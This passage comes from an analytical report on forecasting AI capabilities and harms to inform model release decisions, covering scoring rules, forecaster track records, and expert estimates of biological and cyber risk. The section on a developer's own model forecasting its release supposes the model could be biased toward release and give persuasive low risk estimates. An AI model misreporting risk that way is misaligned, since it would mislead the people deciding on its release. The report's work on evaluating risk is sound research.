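A company can instead ask about warning signs that would leave the market intact, such as an attack costing $100 million or a public method for defeating the filters. Someone still has to estimate how often a catastrophe follows such a sign, and there may be no past cases to learn from.

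### Scoring forecasts that never resolve

If a question will never have an answer, an organiser can score forecasters against one another. In reciprocal scoring, the organiser splits forecasters into two groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to seriously try to find the truth, the best strategy is to do the same. The organiser can therefore ask about harm both with and without a release, and reward both answers, without releasing anything at random. The organiser can also ask directly about the effect of releasing the model, which avoids the selection problem in conditional prices.

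However, the method rewards agreement even when it comes from a shared mistake, as it can. The person in the earlier panel who said 40% had found a way through the safeguards. If the other group doesn't know about the discovery, its median might be 5%, and that person will score best by saying 5% too. Letting people share evidence across the groups before they answer would help, but they could then also coordinate their answers.

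A self-resolving market gives a lone warning a better chance of changing the forecast. People forecast in turn, each seeing the earlier forecasts, and the market has a fixed chance of ending after each one. The organiser then pays most participants according to how closely they matched the final forecast, and pays the last few a flat fee. The final forecast stands in for the truth because the last person has seen the most information. Someone with strong evidence can profit by forecasting early and persuading the others, but so can someone with false evidence if the others believe it.

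Peer prediction scores a person's report of what they have seen by how well it predicts someone else's report. Suppose two testers separately attack a model that has a 20% chance of being flawed. Each tester finds a serious weakness 80% of the time if the model is flawed and 10% of the time if it is sound. The chance that one tester finds a weakness is therefore 57% if the other found one and 14% if the other found nothing. The organiser can turn the first tester's report into a forecast of the second's, either 57% or 14%, and score that forecast against what the second tester reports. As long as the second tester is honest, the first does best by being honest too.

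But the testers can score better by colluding. If both are honest, their average Brier score is about 0.15 (lower is better). If both always report that they found nothing, each is credited with a 14% forecast of an event that never happens and scores about 0.02. An organiser who paid safety testers on these scores alone would therefore reward them for not reporting problems.

Spot checks can prevent this. A third team could thoroughly re-examine one model in ten, and the company could impose a large penalty on testers who failed to report a weakness they had found. This works for facts about the model that a later investigation can establish, but none can establish how much harm a withheld model would have done if released.

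## How accurate combined forecasts have been on questions about AI

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do can usually be checked within a few years, whereas nobody can observe the harm that a withheld model would have done. Since 2021, several groups have made forecasts of AI capabilities and had them scored. Combining people's forecasts has made them more accurate, but the combined forecasts have more often predicted AI progress too late than too early.

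### The Good Judgment Project

The case for combining forecasts rests largely on the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led from 2011 to 2015 in a tournament organised by a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events in world politics and economics. The researchers trained a randomly chosen group, and had some volunteers work alone and others in teams or markets. About an hour's training in probability improved scores by roughly 10%.

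The best forecasters, fewer than 2% of the volunteers, became known as superforecasters. They predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as other participants predicted events 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Combining forecasts made both groups more accurate, but the superforecasters stayed ahead. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives Brier scores, a measure of error, of 0.146 for the superforecasters' combined forecasts and 0.195 for everyone else's, which makes the superforecasters' error about a quarter lower.

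The project also compared polls with prediction markets on the same questions. Market prices were more accurate than a plain average of the poll forecasts. But polls of teams were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then extremised the result by moving it closer to 0% or 100%.

These questions had clear criteria and short deadlines. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* points out that real decisions are messier, and AI is also harder to forecast because last year's rate of progress may be a poor guide to this year's.

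### Steinhardt's contest

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI would reach on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. He recruited forecasters through the platform Hypermind and offered $5,000 in prizes per question.

The forecasters expected a score of 57% by June 2022 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level, and the result was 68%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected 12.7% and the result was 50.3%, far above almost any score they had thought plausible. Progress was slower than they expected on only one benchmark, which tests whether image-recognition systems can resist deliberately altered pictures. Anyone who used these forecasts to plan safeguards would have underestimated the systems' capability and overestimated their robustness.

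The software explains a little of this. In a comment on *AI forecasting one year in*, a participant complained that Hypermind limited how wide a range people could enter. The participant thought that without the limit, there was a 40% chance their range would have included the MMLU result, but was fairly sure it would still have missed the MATH result.

Some forecasts were more accurate in the next round. By June 2023 the scores had reached 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The combined forecast on Metaculus, made a year earlier, was close on both, as was Steinhardt's own. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH roughly right but again put MMLU far too low. Steinhardt had warned them in 2022 that their MMLU median of 72.5% was below the 74.2% he thought AI could reach just by merging two already published methods.

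GPT-4 set the MMLU record. One contestant skipped the forecasting question about that record because they had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did. A developer deciding on a release has this kind of information, and outsiders can't make up for the lack of it with skill.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. Participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters and specialists then discussed the questions in separate groups before joining mixed groups and revising their answers (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, 2023). The organisers offered rewards for accuracy and, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, for written arguments that improved other people's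 forecasts.

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to what happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
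| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were surprised, the superforecasters more so. In the tournament's first stage, they were 95% confident that the top MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%. Google's Minerva model reached 50% that month, up from a previous record of about 7%. One participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress. The superforecasters raised their forecasts after Minerva's result, but their final forecasts were still too low.

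AI specialists may have been more accurate than superforecasters about AI because they expected faster technical progress, not because they understood AI better. Climate specialists also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. They also overestimated the removal of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did. Over all the resolved questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

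Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, a large gain. But the typical participant did worse than the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend. Many questions suited these rules because they concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have done very badly on AI benchmarks. A developer could therefore extend the trend first, then convene a panel only to ask for reasons to expect something different.

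Accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with how worried people were about a catastrophe by 2100. A developer can use past scores to choose people to forecast the next benchmark result, but the scores help little in choosing whose estimates of catastrophic harm to trust, because nobody can yet check those estimates.

### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public about AI (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025)). *Wave 2* (2025) included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Few of the panel's questions have been resolved. When the institute published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, it had not yet identified the most accurate panellists. The institute also had to revise its launch report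 after readers of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that it had misdescribed a question in which panellists predicted what the panel would later conclude.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a LEAP survey that opened on April 20, 2026. Panellists forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that any AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. Since a record can't fall, the public's median was already too low, with more than seven months of the year left.

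The most informative results come from a survey by the website AI Digest. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that the survey drew 421 respondents between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Most respondents expected human-level AI soon and thought it could be disastrous, so one might have expected them to overestimate progress. The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025 and the outcomes, from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

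| Question | Level when the survey opened | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
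| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts were very accurate on mathematics and AI research. Some respondents were helped by OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the known FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The benchmark did not stay useful for long, because by September 2026 a model had scored 97.6% on its hardest tier.

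Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings, which is about as close as a public survey has come to forecasting a release decision. The median forecasts were 60% for a rise from low to medium in hacking, 65% for the same rise in autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three related questions are too few to judge the respondents' accuracy.

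Many respondents to the weapons forecast doubted that a model could invent a truly new threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. The forecast went wrong because OpenAI's definition also covered helping someone with basic training make a known kind of weapon, which they did not expect. Some also thought that OpenAI would avoid reporting a higher rating. Their 30% therefore combined a judgement about biology with one about OpenAI's candour, and a safety committee could not have separated the two from the figure alone.

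People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected it later. As in the 2022 tournament, people's broad views of AI's future did little to predict how accurately they forecast the next year.

### Which way the errors run

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI. Their forecasts were too low for MMLU, MATH, QuALITY, the Olympiad, OSWorld, Cybench, weapons risk and revenue, and too high for SWE-bench and resistance to altered images. These ten results are not independent, because one unexpectedly good year for AI raises many scores at once.

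Experienced forecasters make this error too. Ajeya Cotra of METR came third of the 421 respondents in the 2025 survey. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March, her January forecast of the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked clearly too conservative.

Some forecasts have overestimated AI progress, especially those from individuals who make bold claims in public. *2025 in AI predictions* collects several examples. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year. Another commentator gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025, but none did.

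The bias also seems to be shrinking. The error on MATH in 2022 was nearly 38 percentage points, while the 2025 survey was almost exactly right on two of its five benchmarks. But the 2025 survey erred in two of the areas where developers most need warning. Its largest benchmark error was on hacking, and it underestimated the chance of the higher weapons rating.

Safeguards take time to build, so a developer that expects progress too late may not have them ready. Suppose a developer needs six months to secure its systems and train filters, and expects a dangerous capability in a year. If the capability arrives after three months, the developer must delay the model for another three months or release it without adequate protection. If it takes two years instead, the developer has only built the safeguards earlier than necessary.

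How early a company should plan to be ready depends on the cost of being ready too early and the cost of being late. Suppose each month early costs $5 million and each month late costs $45 million in lost sales and added risk. The company minimises its expected cost by being ready when the chance that the capability has arrived reaches 10%, because 5/(5 + 45) = 0.1. If forecasters give a 10% chance that it arrives within five months and a 50% chance that it arrives within twelve, the company should plan to be ready in five months.

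A developer in this position should therefore care less about whether the median is accurate than about whether surprisingly fast progress is as rare as forecasters say. Forecasters have a worse record on this than on medians. In 2022, both Hypermind's forecasters and the superforecasters gave ranges that were too narrow. A company could use past errors to widen the ranges, but it should keep checking the adjustment, since forecasters may already have widened their own ranges after earlier surprises.

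### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make these forecasts too. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced ForecastBench, the main test of how well they do it. ForecastBench takes new questions from nine sources, including prediction markets and economic data, and scores people and AI systems as the answers become known. New questions matter because a model may have learned the answers to old ones in training.

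The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081. By the following spring, the gap had narrowed from 0.020 to 0.017. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extends the trend and projects a tie in November 2026.

The tie came in July. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a system from the company Cassi and others from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. LEAP's panel had been slower still to expect this. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses a February survey in which the median dates for AI to beat the superforecasters ran from 2028 to 2033.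 (A tie is not yet a win, so that question remains open.)

The comparison has a serious weakness, because the institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024. It estimates how they would do on today's questions by adjusting for difficulty, and acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems are being compared with people who last took part two years ago. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services.

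Direct contests between AI and human forecasters avoid this problem. In early 2026 Metaculus compared a team of the best AI forecasters with ten professionals on 99 questions. The AI team scored −1.25, where zero is a tie and negative scores favor the professionals. It had scored −20.03 in the previous comparison in 2025. The 95% interval for the 2026 score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the AI team could have been slightly better or moderately worse than the professionals. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every individual AI system.

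On September 5 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times. Metaculus users had put the chance of an AI winning that season at 15%, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports. A single cup has only about fifty questions and involves a lot of luck, but given this result and the others, AI systems are most likely about as good as top human forecasters.

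### AI forecasts against market prices

Markets are harder to beat. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several AI agents search the news separately, and each gives a probability. A supervising agent then runs further searches to settle any disagreements between them. Finally, a statistical correction moves the resulting probability closer to 0 or 1.

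On 498 ForecastBench questions, the AI system scored 0.108, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters and 0.145 for the public. On 1,610 harder questions from an active prediction market, it scored 0.126, and the market price scored 0.111. Combining the system's forecast with the price did better than the price alone, so the system had found some information that traders had missed.

Bridgewater's team ran these tests on events that had already happened, and some search results gave away the outcome. They estimate this affected about 1.65% of results. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, calls such tests inconclusive for this reason. The team also tested the system on 64 live markets, but those were too few to show whether the system or the market price was more accurate.

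In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined all 527 entrants on ForecastBench as of August 11. On market questions, entrants see the current market price. Among entrants with enough resolved questions to judge, 442 did worse than they would have by copying that price, and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

Trading profits are a poor measure of forecasting skill because they also depend on timing and the size of bets, and anecdotes about them conflict. One developer turned $35 into $1.94 million on the betting site Kalshi in seven months, but *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites an experiment in which six leading models traded real money there and lost between 16% and 31%. A private question about an unreleased model has no market price to copy, so an AI forecasting the answer has to rely on its own research.

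### Cost and speed

AI lets developers get forecasts on more questions because it is faster and cheaper than human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes and drew on 212 sources. A team of superforecasters would have taken weeks and charged thousands of dollars. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen estimates that AI can do a week of a person's research in half an hour.

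At $8 a question, a safety team could forecast ten kinds of misuse under three release options for $240, and repeat the forecasts whenever engineers changed the filters. An AI system running on the company's own computers could also use confidential test results without anyone showing them to an outside panel.

But these would be conditional forecasts, which are a weak point for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers the author consulted thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. High scores on ForecastBench therefore don't show that AI can estimate how much a set of filters would reduce misuse.

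Establishing a track record also takes longer than producing forecasts. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that reliably detecting an advantage of 0.02 Brier points over a market takes about 350 resolved questions, and detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes roughly four times as many. A developer that settled 100 release questions a year would need about three and a half years to detect the larger advantage, and by then it would have replaced the model many times.

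### Why more copies add little

AI forecasts are cheap, so a company might run the same model a thousand times and average the answers. Averaging a few runs helps. Alur and colleagues found that single runs were unstable because one might miss an important article or start from the wrong base rate. Averaging reduces these accidental errors, but it can't remove an error that every run shares.

The benefit depends on how strongly the errors correlate. If each forecast has an error variance of σ² and any two have a correlation of ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

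σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging ten uncorrelated forecasts reduces the variance to a tenth of a single forecast's. With a correlation of 0.6, averaging ten reduces it only to 0.64 of a single forecast's, the same as averaging about 1.6 independent forecasts. Averaging a thousand forecasts with that correlation is equivalent to averaging only about 1.7 independent ones.

Correlations of this size are plausible. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six Claude and Qwen models 3,000 questions without letting them search for information. The average correlation between the models' squared errors was 0.42 on older events, some of which they could remember from training, and 0.62 on newer ones. The errors were correlated partly because some questions are hard for everyone, but the Claude models in particular also tended to make the same cautious guesses. Newer Claude versions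 were no more accurate than older ones in this test.

Alur and colleagues found that models give forecasts too close to 50%, such as 60% when 85% would be right. This shared caution distorts the forecasts that matter for severe harms. A model might report a 1% risk as 4%, and a thousand runs would produce the same error. A statistical correction can undo some of this, but a developer would have to tune it on ordinary questions, and it might not work for rare disasters.

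Treating copies of a model as independent forecasters is an even worse mistake. Suppose the base rate for some kind of misuse is 10%, and ten copies read the same articles and all forecast 20%. The combined forecast should stay at 20%. If ten people had each reached 20% from wholly independent evidence, it should be 99.7%.

Mixing models from different companies should lower the correlation, and the review of Metaculus's research recommends combining three to seven varied runs. In Metaculus's 2026 contest, teams of two to ten of the strongest AI forecasters performed about equally well, and adding weaker ones beyond ten made the combined forecast worse. For a release decision, a small panel of different models and a few people with different evidence looks more useful than many identical agents.

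### When the developer's own model makes the forecast

Companies that release AI models, including xAI and Google DeepMind, make some of the strongest AI forecasters. A developer that used its own model to forecast the effects of releasing that model would have a conflict of interest. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* notes that developers already have financial reasons to exaggerate their models' benchmark results. A favourable risk forecast could be worth far more to a developer than a benchmark score.

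The developer could get a forecast below its limit without falsifying anything. Suppose its limit for misuse is 3%, and ten runs with slightly different instructions give answers between 2% and 9%. Staff who want to launch could find good reasons to prefer the instructions that produced 2%. They could also choose which test results to give the model, or keep adjusting the statistical correction until the answer looks sensible to them.

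A model's forecasts about its own release may be unreliable. If it underestimates what people can do with systems like itself, its forecast and those of its copies will share that mistake. Training could also bias a model toward its own release, so that it could give a low estimate of the risk with persuasive reasons. Its good record on elections and share prices would not reveal this bias, because those forecasts had no bearing on its release.

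Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. For a launch, this would mean an outside group writes the questions, fixes the instructions in advance, runs models from several companies and keeps every answer. A developer may be reluctant to give a competitor's model its confidential test results. Running other companies' downloadable models on an isolated computer would protect the data, but those models are somewhat weaker forecasters.

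## Expert estimates of harm with and without safeguards

Several groups have asked specialists to estimate directly how much harm AI could do, mostly through biological weapons and cyberattacks. These estimates are the closest available to the figures needed for a break-even calculation. Hardly any of them can be checked against outcomes, and where checks have been possible, specialists have overestimated in some cases and underestimated in others.

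### The risk of a human-caused epidemic

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about biological risks from large language models (LLMs). Participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do and under other assumptions about safeguards. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 78% of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% were familiar with both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

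| Supposition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' answers were similar. The safeguards in the last two rows go well beyond one company's filters. AI companies would have to keep their models' weights private and make the models resistant to jailbreaks, and major economies would have to make sellers of synthetic DNA check customers and orders. A developer comparing these rows in a safety review therefore can't credit its own filters with the whole drop from 1.25% to 0.4%.

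The capability estimates also concern AI in general, so one more model may add much less than the 1.2 percentage points between the first two rows. Some of those points may not come from the capability at all, because respondents had to suppose that AI would pass the test in early 2026, and this might well have led some to expect much stronger models by 2028.

The median respondent thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. When the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025. Models could probably also give strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats, another of the listed capabilities. The experts' own estimates therefore implied a current risk of about 1.5%, not the 0.3% that a reader might take from the study.

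### A laboratory trial that surprised the forecasters

A later survey makes that 1.5% harder to believe. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists almost the same question about 2028, though theirs also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. AI had already passed the virology test when they answered, yet the median was again 0.3%. The surveys were separate, so this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, but the first panel's conditional forecast was a poor guide to what a similar panel would say once the condition was met.

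Estimates also varied widely around the median. A quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. If an epidemic costs $1 trillion, the expected loss is $50 million a year at the first figure and $10 billion at the second.

The survey's main purpose was to forecast the results of a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several AI models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The table shows the share of novices that forecasters expected to complete all three tasks.

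| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents' median | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the groups were about the same size, five people succeeded without AI and four with it. These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate benefit from AI, but the result is far from what most respondents expected. The virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, although 17 people is a small sample.

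Forecasters expected AI to pass written tests later than it did, but they overestimated how much it would help beginners with lab work. A company that raised every AI forecast because past ones were too low would have made the lab work forecast less accurate.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the result and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%, and the range narrowed considerably.

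The most useful estimates for a developer may be those about trials that nobody has run yet. Respondents put the risk at 0.7% if a repeat trial with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, and at 1.3% if half succeeded with AI. A developer could run such a trial on an unreleased model and compare the result with these estimates, which the panel gave before anyone had an interest in justifying a release.

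The estimates of epidemic risk are practically impossible to check. Rejecting an estimate of 1.5% a year with 95% confidence would take about 200 years without an epidemic. Scoring respondents against one another wouldn't expose a mistake they all share.

### Splitting a cyberattack into steps

Experts who are asked for the probability of an epidemic have to work out in their heads how a test score could lead to a disaster. The alternative is to write out the steps in between. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does this with a simple model that draws on historical cases and expert estimates. The research group SaferAI has done the same for cyberattacks in much more detail.

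Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each model, the expected damage per year is

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They split an attack's chance of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker tactics such as breaking in, moving through a network and stealing data. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so they multiply the chances of the steps. The steps are related, so experts estimate the chance of each one assuming the attacker has completed the one before. For example, if the same skilled half of attackers can both break in and move through the network, the chance of doing both is 50%, but multiplying two unconditional estimates would give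 25%.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling (2025)* describes a method in which modellers first estimate the risk with little or no use of AI. They then choose benchmarks and ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. SaferAI used Cybench, which has 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. A developer can then enter a new model's benchmark score and get a new risk estimate without consulting the experts again.

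That only works while better models still score higher on the benchmark. An earlier SaferAI pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation (2025)*, points out that US nuclear regulators also rely on expert estimates, but a reactor's design doesn't change every few months. SaferAI took 55% as the best Cybench score in late 2025, but by July 2026 models were solving about 93% of the benchmark.

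SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one of the nine attack models, which covered a ransomware attack on a small business. For each factor and difficulty level, every expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. Superforecasters then led a discussion of the differences, and the experts revised their answers. One attack model required 50 such estimates from each person, so SaferAI had an AI model simulate five different experts for the other eight attack models.

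To combine the answers, a computer picks an expert, draws a random value from that person's range for each factor, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, gives a range for the total damage. Each round draws all its values from one expert because someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the next.

### How small disagreements multiply

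The numbers in this example are invented. Two experts assess a ransomware attack without AI, and expert B's figure for each factor is 1.5 times expert A's.

| Factor | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of breaking in | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of then spreading through the network | 40% | 60% |
| Chance of then locking the files | 50% | 75% |
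| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $3 million |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$160 million** | **$1.82 billion** |

A 1.5-fold disagreement on one line doesn't look serious, but six in the same direction make the totals differ by a factor of 11 (1.5⁶). If the disagreements were in random directions, some would cancel, and the typical gap would be about 2.7-fold (1.5 to the power of √6).

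Suppose both experts agree that a new AI model would raise each of the six factors by 20%, roughly tripling the damage (1.2⁶ ≈ 3). That adds $318 million a year by A's estimates and $3.6 billion by B's. If the launch is worth $1 billion, its value exceeds the added damage by A's estimates but not by B's, even though they agree about the model's effect on every factor.

Suppose A and B also agree that filters would prevent 80% of the added damage. A's estimate of the added damage then falls to $64 million and B's to $724 million. Both would now accept the launch, even though their estimates still differ elevenfold.

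### What SaferAI's experts and AI estimated

The real experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. Their disagreement about quantities grew with the difficulty of the benchmark tasks. Some answers suggest that the exercise was hard to do well. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability.

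In the ransomware model, the AI's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The model multiplies these estimates together, so the experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was in some cases more than ten times the AI's. The AI also sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable attacker, which makes little sense if that attacker can do everything the weaker one can.

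The estimates implied that the AI of late 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine models and lowered it in two. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to AI tools misleading skilled attackers and partly to the simulated experts giving ranges that were too narrow. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help rank risks and direct spending on defences.

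SaferAI's models leave out safeguards, which is their biggest omission for a release decision. SaferAI assumed that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous abilities, because determined people could still get past most filters. The models therefore give the same estimates for a full release and a restricted one, although another factor for the chance of getting access would be easy to add.

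Anterola, Ball and colleagues added such a factor in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). They estimated that public access to a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to cybercrime damage. To bring this below $1 billion, restricted access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access (1 ÷ 67.9).

They chose the inputs themselves, without a panel, and call the results illustrative. Their other estimates scale with their starting figure for existing cybercrime, which is $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also left out any help AI gives defenders. Even if defenders cancelled out all the extra phishing and other mass-market crime, $18 billion in added harm would remain, so their conclusion that public access adds more than $1 billion would hold even if their inputs were well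 off. Their conclusion about restricted access is not as robust, because it depends on safeguard figures that nobody has measured.

An increase of $68 billion would also be very hard to detect afterwards, because it is about 14% of the estimated total, and the high end of the range for that total is ten times the low end. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues considered the evidence too thin to support any numerical estimate.

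### Forecasts of faster AI research

Harm from automated AI research is even harder to split into steps, because it could happen in more than one way. METR (2025) ran a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, involving eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration, defined as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

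The specialists' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When participants supposed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians moved to 20.5% and 18%, so that result would settle most of the disagreement. Success on day-long research tasks would have settled little, since many participants already expected it by 2027. A developer can use answers like these to decide which test is worth building.

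No such test emerged for the consequences. Participants estimated the chance of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 and a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year. The specialists' median estimates were above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, and the gap remained.

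Similar proportional increases in estimated risk can lead to very different decisions. If faster research doubled both estimates, the typical specialist's would rise by at least 18 percentage points and the typical superforecaster's by at most half a point. For a harm of $200 billion, the expected loss would rise by at least $36 billion under the specialist's estimate and at most $1 billion under the superforecaster's.

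METR warns that the sample was small, that some participants seem to have read the questions differently, and that they disagreed by orders of magnitude on several questions. But Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in the earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) also generally gave lower estimates of catastrophic biological risk than specialists did. The estimates a developer gets therefore depend partly on who is chosen for the panel.

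### Whether a risk estimate should decide a launch

A risk threshold sets how much harm, at what probability, is too much, whereas a capability threshold concerns what a model can do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight-hours. UK nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

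They see advantages in such limits for AI. A company could hold biological and cyber risks to the same standard, whereas separate capability thresholds may be stricter for one than the other. If it sets the limit in advance, it can't wait to see an estimate and then call it acceptable. It can also choose the cheapest safeguard that keeps the risk within the limit.

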